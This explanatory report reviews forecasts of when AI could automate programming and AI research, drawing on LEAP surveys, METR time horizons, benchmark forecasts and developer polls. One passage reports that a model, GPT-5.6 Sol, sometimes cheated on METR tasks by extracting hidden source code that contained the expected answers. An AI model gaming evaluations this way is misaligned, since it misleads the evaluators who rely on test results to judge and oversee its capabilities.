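The text of the "rapid" scenario that panelists read refers only to freelance software engineers, though the scenario is often summarised, including by Murphy and colleagues, as AI outdoing any human software engineer. Freelancers usually get a defined project with an agreed result, while an employee may look after the same system for years and help decide what to build next. The scenario is therefore closer to a question about tasks than about the whole job.

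Each scenario also covers much more than software and research. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize, and robots repair the plumbing in homes they have never entered. Panelists choose the scenario that fits best overall. If AI surpassed every programmer by 2030 but robots still couldn't reliably repair plumbing, a panelist could reasonably choose "moderate", so the 2030 vote won't settle whether AI can replace programmers.

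### A share reported as a probability

LEAP asked experts to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario when surveyed in December 2030. On average, they predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues, who published the results in November 2025, reported this as a 23% chance of a world closest to that scenario, but a predicted share of votes is different from the probability of an event. Someone who expects a candidate to win 23% of the vote may think the candidate has no chance of being elected.

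Yarrow Bouchard, an Effective Altruism Forum user, spotted the mistake, and another user, titotal, explained it in detail in December 2025. The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose a scenario, but a footnote in the report described the question as asking for the probability that the panel would choose it, and the main text presented the answers as the probability of the scenario itself. A perfectly rational person would give different answers to these three questions.

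Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, since experts rarely all agree. On average, they should expect a share of 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so 35% also gives them the best expected score. If LEAP used absolute error, their best answer would be 20%, the share they expect in the likelier case. Both answers differ from the panelist's own 23% estimate, which a reader couldn't work out from the answer alone.

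Few panelists probably did this calculation. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were supposed to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it. The organisers confused the questions in their own report, so other panelists probably confused them too.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes, which can be counted. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so a direct forecast of "rapid progress" would be impossible to score. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, added that a colleague who would call progress rapid whatever happened could still usefully predict how everyone else would vote.

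titotal accepts the case for scoring but replies that a single question can't separate what people think about AI from what they think about the panel. Someone might predict a large vote for "rapid" because they expect rapid progress, or because they expect the panel to exaggerate. titotal suggests asking people for their own probability of each scenario first, and then for a prediction of the panel's answer, which the organisers could score. This seems clearly better, and would add little to a survey that already takes 44 minutes. titotal also agrees that the error concerns one question out of 18 and doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

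If panelists answered the question as written, the average expert can't have been confident that the panel would choose "rapid". A share of votes can't be negative, so someone who expects "rapid" to get 23% of the votes on average can give at most a 46% chance that half the panel or more will choose it. That chance could also be zero, because the same person could be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will see it differently. If panelists misread the question and gave their own probabilities, the original wording happens to describe their answers correctly. The published average probably mixes both kinds of answer. Half of the experts gave figures between 10% and 30%, so few of them can have considered rapid progress the most likely outcome, however they read the question.

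Members of the public gave an average of 26%, although they expected slower progress than experts on most other questions. The question asked them to predict what experts would say, and they may have done so, assuming that experts are enthusiastic about AI.

Bouchard also objects that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, and seeing so much progress labelled "slow" may have influenced their answers. The objection is weaker for software. By May 2026, more than four years before the scenario's deadline, METR had measured a model succeeding 80% of the time at programming tasks that take an expert about three hours.

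### Every desk job by 2050

In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that "artificial general intelligence" exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median of 2047, even though they tend to expect less progress than experts do.

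Multiplying the experts' median answers to the two questions gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

The question counts AI as generally intelligent if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Such an AI must be able to do most of the work in programming and AI research, but it must also reach that level in every other desk job, including those of lawyers, fund managers and psychotherapists. If AI reached that level in programming in 2030 but in psychotherapy only in 2050, it wouldn't count as generally intelligent until 2050.

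If there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to do every desk job by 2050, there is at least a 40% chance that it will be able to do programmers' and AI researchers' work by then. The chance could be much higher, but the forecast doesn't show how much higher.

Even AI that met the definition might not be able to replace AI researchers or software engineers. It would have to outperform people on only 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and the other 10% of an AI researcher's tasks could include choosing what to study. Under the definition, it can also cost up to five times as much as a person, and few companies would pay that for work their staff can do. But AI could speed up research a great deal without meeting the definition, which also covers skills that AI research doesn't need, such as practising law.

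In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute also describes the event as AI exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so anyone quoting the 2050 date should give the full definition.

This question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, but respondents still have to predict the panel's opinion. The present panel won't exist for most of the period the question covers. Its three years began in June 2025 and end in mid-2028, before even the vote on the 2030 scenarios. The organisers have said they would recruit a similar panel for that vote if necessary. Nobody can know who would vote in 2050, or whether those voters would still use 2025 professionals as their standard.

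LEAP's date is later than ESPAI's date for HLMI, although most of LEAP's conditions are easier to meet. HLMI covers every task, including physical work, and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet ESPAI's respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2047. LEAP's question is stricter in requiring AI to beat top professionals instead of ordinary workers. This hardly seems enough to explain the difference, especially since LEAP's panelists had seen two and a half more years of progress. LEAP's question is about occupations and the HLMI question is about tasks, so the later date fits the pattern in ESPAI, where respondents gave later dates whenever a question mentioned jobs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two surveys also reached different people.

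### The wave on AI research

LEAP devoted its fourth wave, in November and December 2025, to AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether panelists expected AI's self-improvement to make its abilities grow explosively. Panelists forecast measures that ought to change if AI took over more of the research and development, including scores on a hard programming test and the share of junior staff among new hires. The results the institute highlighted do not include a date for automating research.

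One measure was the market value of top AI companies per employee. It was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, and the median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. If AI did most of a company's research, the company could grow without hiring, and the ratio might rise much faster. The forecast rise of about 40% in five years suggests the median expert didn't expect this by 2030. But the ratio also depends on stock prices. In explaining their forecasts, some panelists said AI agents would bring in more revenue without more staff, while others said AI companies were overvalued.

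Panelists also forecast when three companies would each be worth at least $10 billion with no more than five full-time employees. That is at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the figure for top AI companies in 2025. Such companies would need AI or outside contractors to do nearly all their work. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032, and superforecasters by the end of 2033. This could happen while large companies still employed thousands of people. The forecasts suggest that experts expect some companies to run with almost no human engineers well before AI can do every desk job.

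Experiments on AI models need computing power, so a shortage of hardware may limit research even if AI does the researchers' work. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. This growth is fast but within the range the International Energy Agency projects, so it doesn't suggest that experts expected an explosion.

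Two later waves asked for forecasts that assumed one of the 2030 scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked panelists to estimate risks under slow and rapid progress. The median expert gave a 5% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid, and a 1% chance if it is slow. These estimates don't depend on how likely rapid progress is, so they neither repeat nor correct the mistake about the 23%.

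The tenth wave, which ended on 7 July 2026, covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Growth of 5% would be a historic change, but it is modest for a scenario in which AI has been doing years of research in weeks since 2030. The median expert also gave a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Most of the panel apparently thinks factories, laws and habits would slow the economic effects of automated research.

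### Would AI researchers speed up AI progress?

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast, first without any conditions and then assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability by 2027.

They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The event happens if effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a demanding standard because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown fourfold each year, it would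 have to grow 64-fold each year (4 × 4 × 4) to make three years' progress in one.

Effective compute cannot be measured directly. Old and new models differ too much for a single test to compare them, so the question relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Some participants' written explanations suggest that they understood the definition differently.

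The median expert gave a 20% chance of the threefold speed-up, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These medians rose to 20.5% and 18% on the condition that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the two groups.

The experts' figure hardly changed, perhaps because they already expected AI to succeed at such projects by 2027. They may also have doubted that doing projects well would be enough to speed up the whole field. Their answer to another question supports the second explanation. The experts in the pilot considered a threefold speed-up more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts seem to have thought that AI would be much more likely to speed up the field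 if it could do a researcher's whole job than if it could complete month-long projects.

High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would have changed few participants' minds. Many already expected AI to outperform people on it by 2027. One explained that speeding up research takes novelty and open-ended planning, which the benchmark doesn't measure well.

The deadline also lowered the probabilities. The last two-year period that could count runs from January 2027 to December 2028. If AI matched top researchers in mid-2027, a quarter of that period would already have passed. A participant who was convinced that automated research would triple the speed of progress by 2032 could therefore still give a low answer.

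Both groups thought the use of physical computing power was unlikely to grow much faster, and that the most likely source of a speed-up was better training of models after their initial training. AI researchers can invent better methods, but expanding computing power also requires building chips and power stations.

The groups disagreed far more about what a speed-up would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress had become three or ten times faster. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to transform energy use. The superforecasters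 were divided about whether it had arrived, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

With so few participants, one person changing their mind could move these medians by many percentage points, because the median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth. On several questions, participants' answers differed by factors of thousands or more, and METR warns that this makes some of the combined figures unreliable.

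The eight experts weren't typical AI researchers either. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three others had done research in machine learning. All eight had experience forecasting AI trends, and people who choose to do that may be more likely than most researchers to expect dramatic change. METR recommends finding out why the two groups disagree before surveying a larger and more representative sample.

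## How well did forecasters foresee AI's progress in programming?

Programming contests and coding tests have already produced results to compare with earlier forecasts, though forecasts of when AI will replace programmers can't be scored yet. On most questions about these contests and tests, AI improved faster than the typical forecaster expected. Some forecasts were too high, mainly those from people who expected very fast progress.

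### The informatics olympiad

In February 2022, DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode system did about as well as the median human in programming contests. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) opened that September. It concerned the International Olympiad in Informatics, an annual programming contest for school students, so forecasters had to judge how long AI would take to improve from median performance to a gold medal.

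The question resolved to 3 February 2025. The last median, from 42 forecasters, was 28 November 2025, almost ten months too late. In December 2024, the Metaculus median had been January 2026. In both cases the event came earlier than the middle half of the forecast range, so forecasters had given it less than a 25% chance of happening so soon.

A comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's paper on its o3 model. The paper reports that o3 earned a gold medal on the 2024 olympiad and a rating on par with elite humans on Codeforces, a website that ranks competitive programmers.

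A ten-month error is small for a question that allowed any date up to 2079. The community's baseline score averaged about 100 while the question was open, but the final score was 4.2 because the remaining years counted as zeros.

The crowd also seems to have predicted too late a date on the Metaculus question about when AI would solve over 80% of competition-level problems on the first try. In October 2025, the median forecast was May 2027, according to a list of questions on a page by RyanBeck (2024). By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was solving 90.5% of the competitive programming problems in a test called LiveCodeBench, according to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026). This result doesn't settle the question, because Metaculus wrote its criteria in 2021, before that test existed, but it suggests that AI had the ability months before the median date.

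### Fifteen hard problems

LiveCodeBench Pro is a harder test, with problems from Codeforces, the informatics olympiad and the ICPC, a contest for university teams. At its release, the best model solved none of the "hard" problems without outside tools. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the best score on these problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030.

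OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years ahead of the experts' forecast. Later problem sets may be harder, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the answer to its question will be at least 33%. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected a score of 60% or more by 2030, much higher than the median expert's forecast.

The test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A reader commented that when LEAP asked the question, the top four models had each solved just one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the total, which the reader considered a smaller advance than the jump in the top score suggests.

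Luck may also have raised the top score. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, there would be an almost 40% chance that at least one did so. The experts were clearly wrong about the top score, but 15 problems are too few to show how far they underestimated what AI could do.

Later results point to further progress. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists overall ratings on the Codeforces scale, which runs from about 800 for a novice to 3,800 for the best humans. By mid-2026, GPT-5 had a rating of 2,176, Gemini 3 Pro 2,439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2,887. These ratings cover more than the hard problems, so they can't be converted into a percentage comparable to the experts' 14%.

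In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI's progress outside programming, on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

### The longest task AI can complete

METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's "80% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it an 80% chance of success.

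For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the curve gives a 50% chance of completing a task of 2 hours 17 minutes and, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), an 80% chance for one of 25 minutes. Extending it to eight-hour tasks gives about a 26% chance. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP began its eighth survey on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so over four fifths of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened before the survey closed.

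The panel's longer forecasts look even more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2026, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven months. The experts' two medians imply a doubling time of around three years, so they must have expected growth to slow sharply.

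Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who knew this might have expected slower growth once AI's horizon passed 30 minutes.

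People who follow these measurements closely have also been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in a forecasting survey for 2025 and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Less than two months after the original forecast, Cotra (2026) raised it to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

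These time horizons are getting harder to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection had only 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. For the Mythos result, that gives a range of about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

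Cheating creates even more uncertainty. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts such attempts as failures, but counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to over 270 hours.

METR changed its tests again in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that some of AI's abilities are still growing exponentially. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses models' scores on other benchmarks to estimate what METR's earlier test would have shown. The estimate for the longest 80% horizon is 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, nearly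 eight times the experts' forecast for the end of the year. Even if this extrapolation were three times too high, AI would already have passed the eight-hour mark that experts expected around 2030.

Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, commenters on tdo's post compared recent results with the scenario in *AI 2027*, which predicted a score of 85% by the end of that month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. The best model had scored about 75%. One of the scenario's curves also showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but the record was only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

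### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most accurate group forecast of coding and research benchmarks came from a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Its 421 participants predicted results for the end of 2025. They were an unusual group, recruited mainly through the site's newsletter and social media. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 73% said they had worked on or studied AI.

The research group Epoch AI helped analyse the results. About two thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, so the table also gives the higher starting scores available to them.

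| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improve machine-learning code; 1 is the level of human experts | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in Python projects | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Solve professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Carry out simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
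| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench is the closest of the five benchmarks to AI research. Its seven tasks include fine-tuning a small language model and making code run faster on a graphics chip. The forecast was almost exact, although the result covers only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, in which case the forecast was too low. Some participants predicted scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, so they can't have read the question carefully.

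Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Several argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on the test, and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and can't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%. Faulty questions probably weren't the main reason, since 87% of the problems had been solved at some point by at least one model.

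Forecasters underestimated AI performance on Cybench by 20 percentage points. Some gave low forecasts because the tasks looked hard, without checking how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm regulators, so their forecasts depended on what they expected companies to report as well as on what they thought AI could do.

The other two tests have less to do with programming. The OSWorld forecast was 12.6 points too low, but a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, so the starting score and the result aren't fully comparable. Combining early and late answers made the FrontierMath forecast more accurate, because the median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

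Participants could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark, so most people had a reasonable sense of their own uncertainty. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the intervals contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

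An outdated starting figure explains part of that error. The survey listed revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that it would be naive to conclude from the group's roughly accurate benchmark forecasts that HLMI is on track for 2030, the group's median date. Accuracy on next year's benchmark scores did not show whose long-term date was right, since participants who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, a difference well within chance (p = 0.39).

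The survey for 2026, which closed in January, added questions about "uplift", the extra speed people gain from using AI. Uplift is much closer to the question of automated research than a test score is, but it is also much harder to verify. Outsiders can check a forecast about Cybench themselves, but they may have to rely on a company's account to check one about uplift. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded, according to Newsroom America's summary, that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress there. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret it.

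### ESPAI's coding tasks

AI researchers surveyed for ESPAI in October 2023 forecast when three coding tasks would become feasible for AI, and these forecasts can now be compared with what AI does. In a chart by Grace and colleagues, all three tasks reach a 50% chance of being feasible by about 2035 at the latest. A task counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it with a year's work.

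The easiest task is to write a simple algorithm in Python, such as one that sorts a list, from a description and some examples. AI can clearly do this, since the best models solve about nine in ten of the harder problems in LiveCodeBench. The organisers kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI could already do it, so this one may have been feasible before anyone answered in 2023.

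Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. By March 2026, according to Cotra, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run), and had converted a large game to run on a different system. Each would have taken a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, and a business would want a person to check any code that handles money. Still, a payment site is a smaller and more familiar project than a compiler, so AI very probably met ESPAI's definition at least two years before 2028.

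Finding and patching a security flaw in a popular open-source project requires two abilities that AI Digest's benchmarks measure separately. By the end of 2025, the best models solved 82% of Cybench's tasks, many of which involve finding a weakness in a program, and fixed 81% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real open-source projects. Competition organisers planted the flaws in Cybench, and flaws that a project's own developers have missed may be harder to find. But a laboratory given a year could almost certainly have combined the two abilities, so this task was probably feasible by then as well.

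AI therefore reached these three milestones early, or at least no later than respondents expected. These milestones aren't a random sample of the 39 tasks on ESPAI's list, many of which involve games, robots or mathematics, so they don't show that respondents were generally too cautious.

### Do errors about tests carry over to whole jobs?

People who underestimated AI on coding tests may also have underestimated how soon it will be able to do a programmer's job. The best argument for this is that jobs consist of tasks, and the longer a task is, the more it resembles a job. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but teams routinely split up projects that last months. If AI could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some AI agents could divide a large project into pieces and others could do the pieces, so together they might be able to complete software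 projects of any size.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they work on. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so Cotra thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large share of software.

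AI's usefulness may have grown faster than its test scores suggested. Forecasters who were right about test scores expected only about half the revenue that AI companies achieved, and customers pay for AI because it is useful to them. But a company can earn billions from tools that help programmers but can't replace any of them.

The best argument against is that tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs:

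- The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an employee who knows it well.
- The tasks cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity.
- The tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

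Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from their work. METR's November tests included designing a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI's designs useful.

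Naam compares estimated results on METR's test with data on real work from inside two AI companies. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google observed. Naam's figures imply that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work was about 12 minutes. Naam acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make AI look less capable than it is.

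Real tasks also seem to vary more in difficulty than their length suggests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If they also fail a fifth of 12-minute tasks, length can't be the main obstacle. The type of work matters a great deal, since the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

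AI is improving at real work too, so these results don't show that late forecasts for whole jobs are right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its target date for an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

If someone was wrong about AI's test scores, how much they should change their forecast for jobs depends on the reasons behind it. Epoch AI gives the example of forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who mainly disagree about how informative benchmarks are about progress towards HLMI. Someone who expects AI to take decades to replace programmers because they think scores will rise slowly should change their mind if scores rise quickly. They would have no reason to do so if they had expected the quick rise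 but thought scores were a poor measure of the job.

ESPAI's respondents expected AI to take about five years to be able to build the payment site, and it took at most about two and a half. If they overestimated every wait by the same number of years, the earliest possible 50% date for the job of AI researcher would move only from 2053 to about 2050. If they overestimated every wait by the same proportion, it would move to 2038. A proportional error fits people who misjudged the speed of AI progress in general, while a fixed error fits people who were right about how much harder a job is than a task. We can't tell from a few coding tasks which mistake the respondents made, and ESPAI didn't record their reasons.

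## What do software developers expect to happen to their jobs?

Most software developers who answer polls don't think AI threatens their current job. In Stack Overflow's 2025 annual survey, 64% of respondents said AI wasn't a threat, 15% said it was, and 21% weren't sure. This doesn't show that most of them expect AI to remain unable to do their work. Developers may feel safe even if they expect AI to take over programming, or feel threatened even by AI that programs badly.

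### Stack Overflow's question

Stack Overflow first asked developers "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" in 2024 (Stack Overflow, 2024) and used the same wording in 2025. The table gives the 2024 results from its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and the 2025 results from Stack Overflow (2025).

| Year and group | Answers | No | Not sure | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, everyone | 36,328 | 68.3% | 19.6% | 12.1% |
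| 2024, professional developers | 28,142 | 69.6% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| 2024, people learning to code | 4,068 | 57.9% | 27.1% | 15.0% |
| 2024, other people who code | 4,118 | 69.7% | 18.1% | 12.2% |
| 2025, everyone | 36,000 | 63.6% | 21.3% | 15.0% |

The share of respondents who felt threatened rose from 12.1% in 2024 to 15.0% in 2025. With so many answers, chance alone can't explain the rise, but a change in who got the question might. In 2024, Stack Overflow probably put the question only to people who used AI tools, because 36,328 people answered it and about 37,600 said they currently used such tools. The two numbers are similarly close for professionals, learners and other coders. In 2025, about as many people answered it as answered a general question about looking for a new role (35,451), which suggests that non-users answered it too. If non-users feel more threatened than users, including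 them would have raised the share even if nobody had changed their mind.

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) mistakenly reports that concern about AI replacing jobs "stayed flat at 15.0%". It compares 2024 figures for people learning to code with 2025 figures for all respondents.

Tech Brew (2025) asked Stack Overflow's analyst, Yepis, why the share of developers who felt safe had fallen. Yepis suggested that developers had become warier and were wondering which part of their job would change over the next three to five years. If Yepis is right, some of those who stopped answering "no" were worried that their job would change rather than disappear.

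The headline results on work and AI from the 2026 survey don't cover whether developers see AI as a threat to their jobs. Stack Overflow (2026) does report that 33% of developers were unhappy at work, up from 28% a year earlier, although 62% viewed AI tools favourably. People can be unhappy at work for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about automation.

The share who said they worked in a one-person organisation also rose, from about 4% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents are helping developers to work alone, but it also found that the share calling themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed had hardly changed. The 2025 figure came from respondents who said they were employed, so the rise may be partly because more self-employed people were asked the question in 2026.

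### Are junior developers more worried?

In the 2024 results, people learning to code were less confident than professionals, mainly because more of them were unsure. The share answering "yes" was only 3.3 percentage points higher among learners. Many learners have no programming job for AI to threaten, so this isn't quite a comparison of junior and senior staff. Those learners may have answered about the job they hoped to get.

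Other surveys also suggest that beginners have more to worry about. *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, 2026) reports on a study in which junior workers feared for their long-term careers. Stack Overflow's question about the "current job" could easily miss this fear, because a junior developer might feel sure of keeping their job for two more years and still doubt that anyone will be hiring programmers in ten years.

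The jobs website DevITJobs got 15,729 responses to a survey of IT professionals in Europe. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 94% said their workplace already used AI tools, and 82% still thought it was worthwhile to learn to code. It also reports that junior developers were under pressure. These results are compatible, since coding may remain useful, for instance for checking what AI produces, even if it no longer leads easily to a first job. As a jobs website, DevITJobs has an interest in people wanting to become programmers.

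Seniority may matter less than how AI has affected workers' confidence, though. In a survey of tech workers by Lenny's Newsletter (2026), a tech industry publication, about half felt AI had made them more capable and confident, while the other half felt less sure of their value. This split predicted how they felt about their careers better than role or seniority did. The finding is partly circular, because feeling confident about one's value is nearly the same as feeling good about one's career.

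Four in ten of these tech workers were worried about losing their job, compared with the 15% of Stack Overflow's respondents who had called AI a threat a year earlier. We can't use these figures to measure how much fear of AI grew, because the newsletter surveyed other kinds of tech workers as well as programmers, and people can worry about losing their job for reasons unrelated to AI.

Many developers expect their work to change without expecting to lose it. The World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026) reports that in 2025, four in ten developers said AI had already expanded their career opportunities, and nearly seven in ten expected their role to change further in 2026.

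### What counts as a threat

A developer will lose their job to AI only if AI becomes good enough at the work, their employer uses it, the employer responds by cutting staff instead of producing more software, and the developer is among those cut.

Suppose a developer sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most of their work within five years, a 40% chance that their employer would then cut staff, and a 30% chance that they would be among those cut. Multiplying the three gives about a 7% chance of losing their job this way. Two developers with these same expectations could disagree about whether 7% counts as a threat, and so give opposite answers. Neither answer would show that both think AI is more likely than not to be able to do most of their work.

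The question has no deadline, so someone who plans to retire in 2030 can also answer "no" while expecting AI to do the whole job by 2032.

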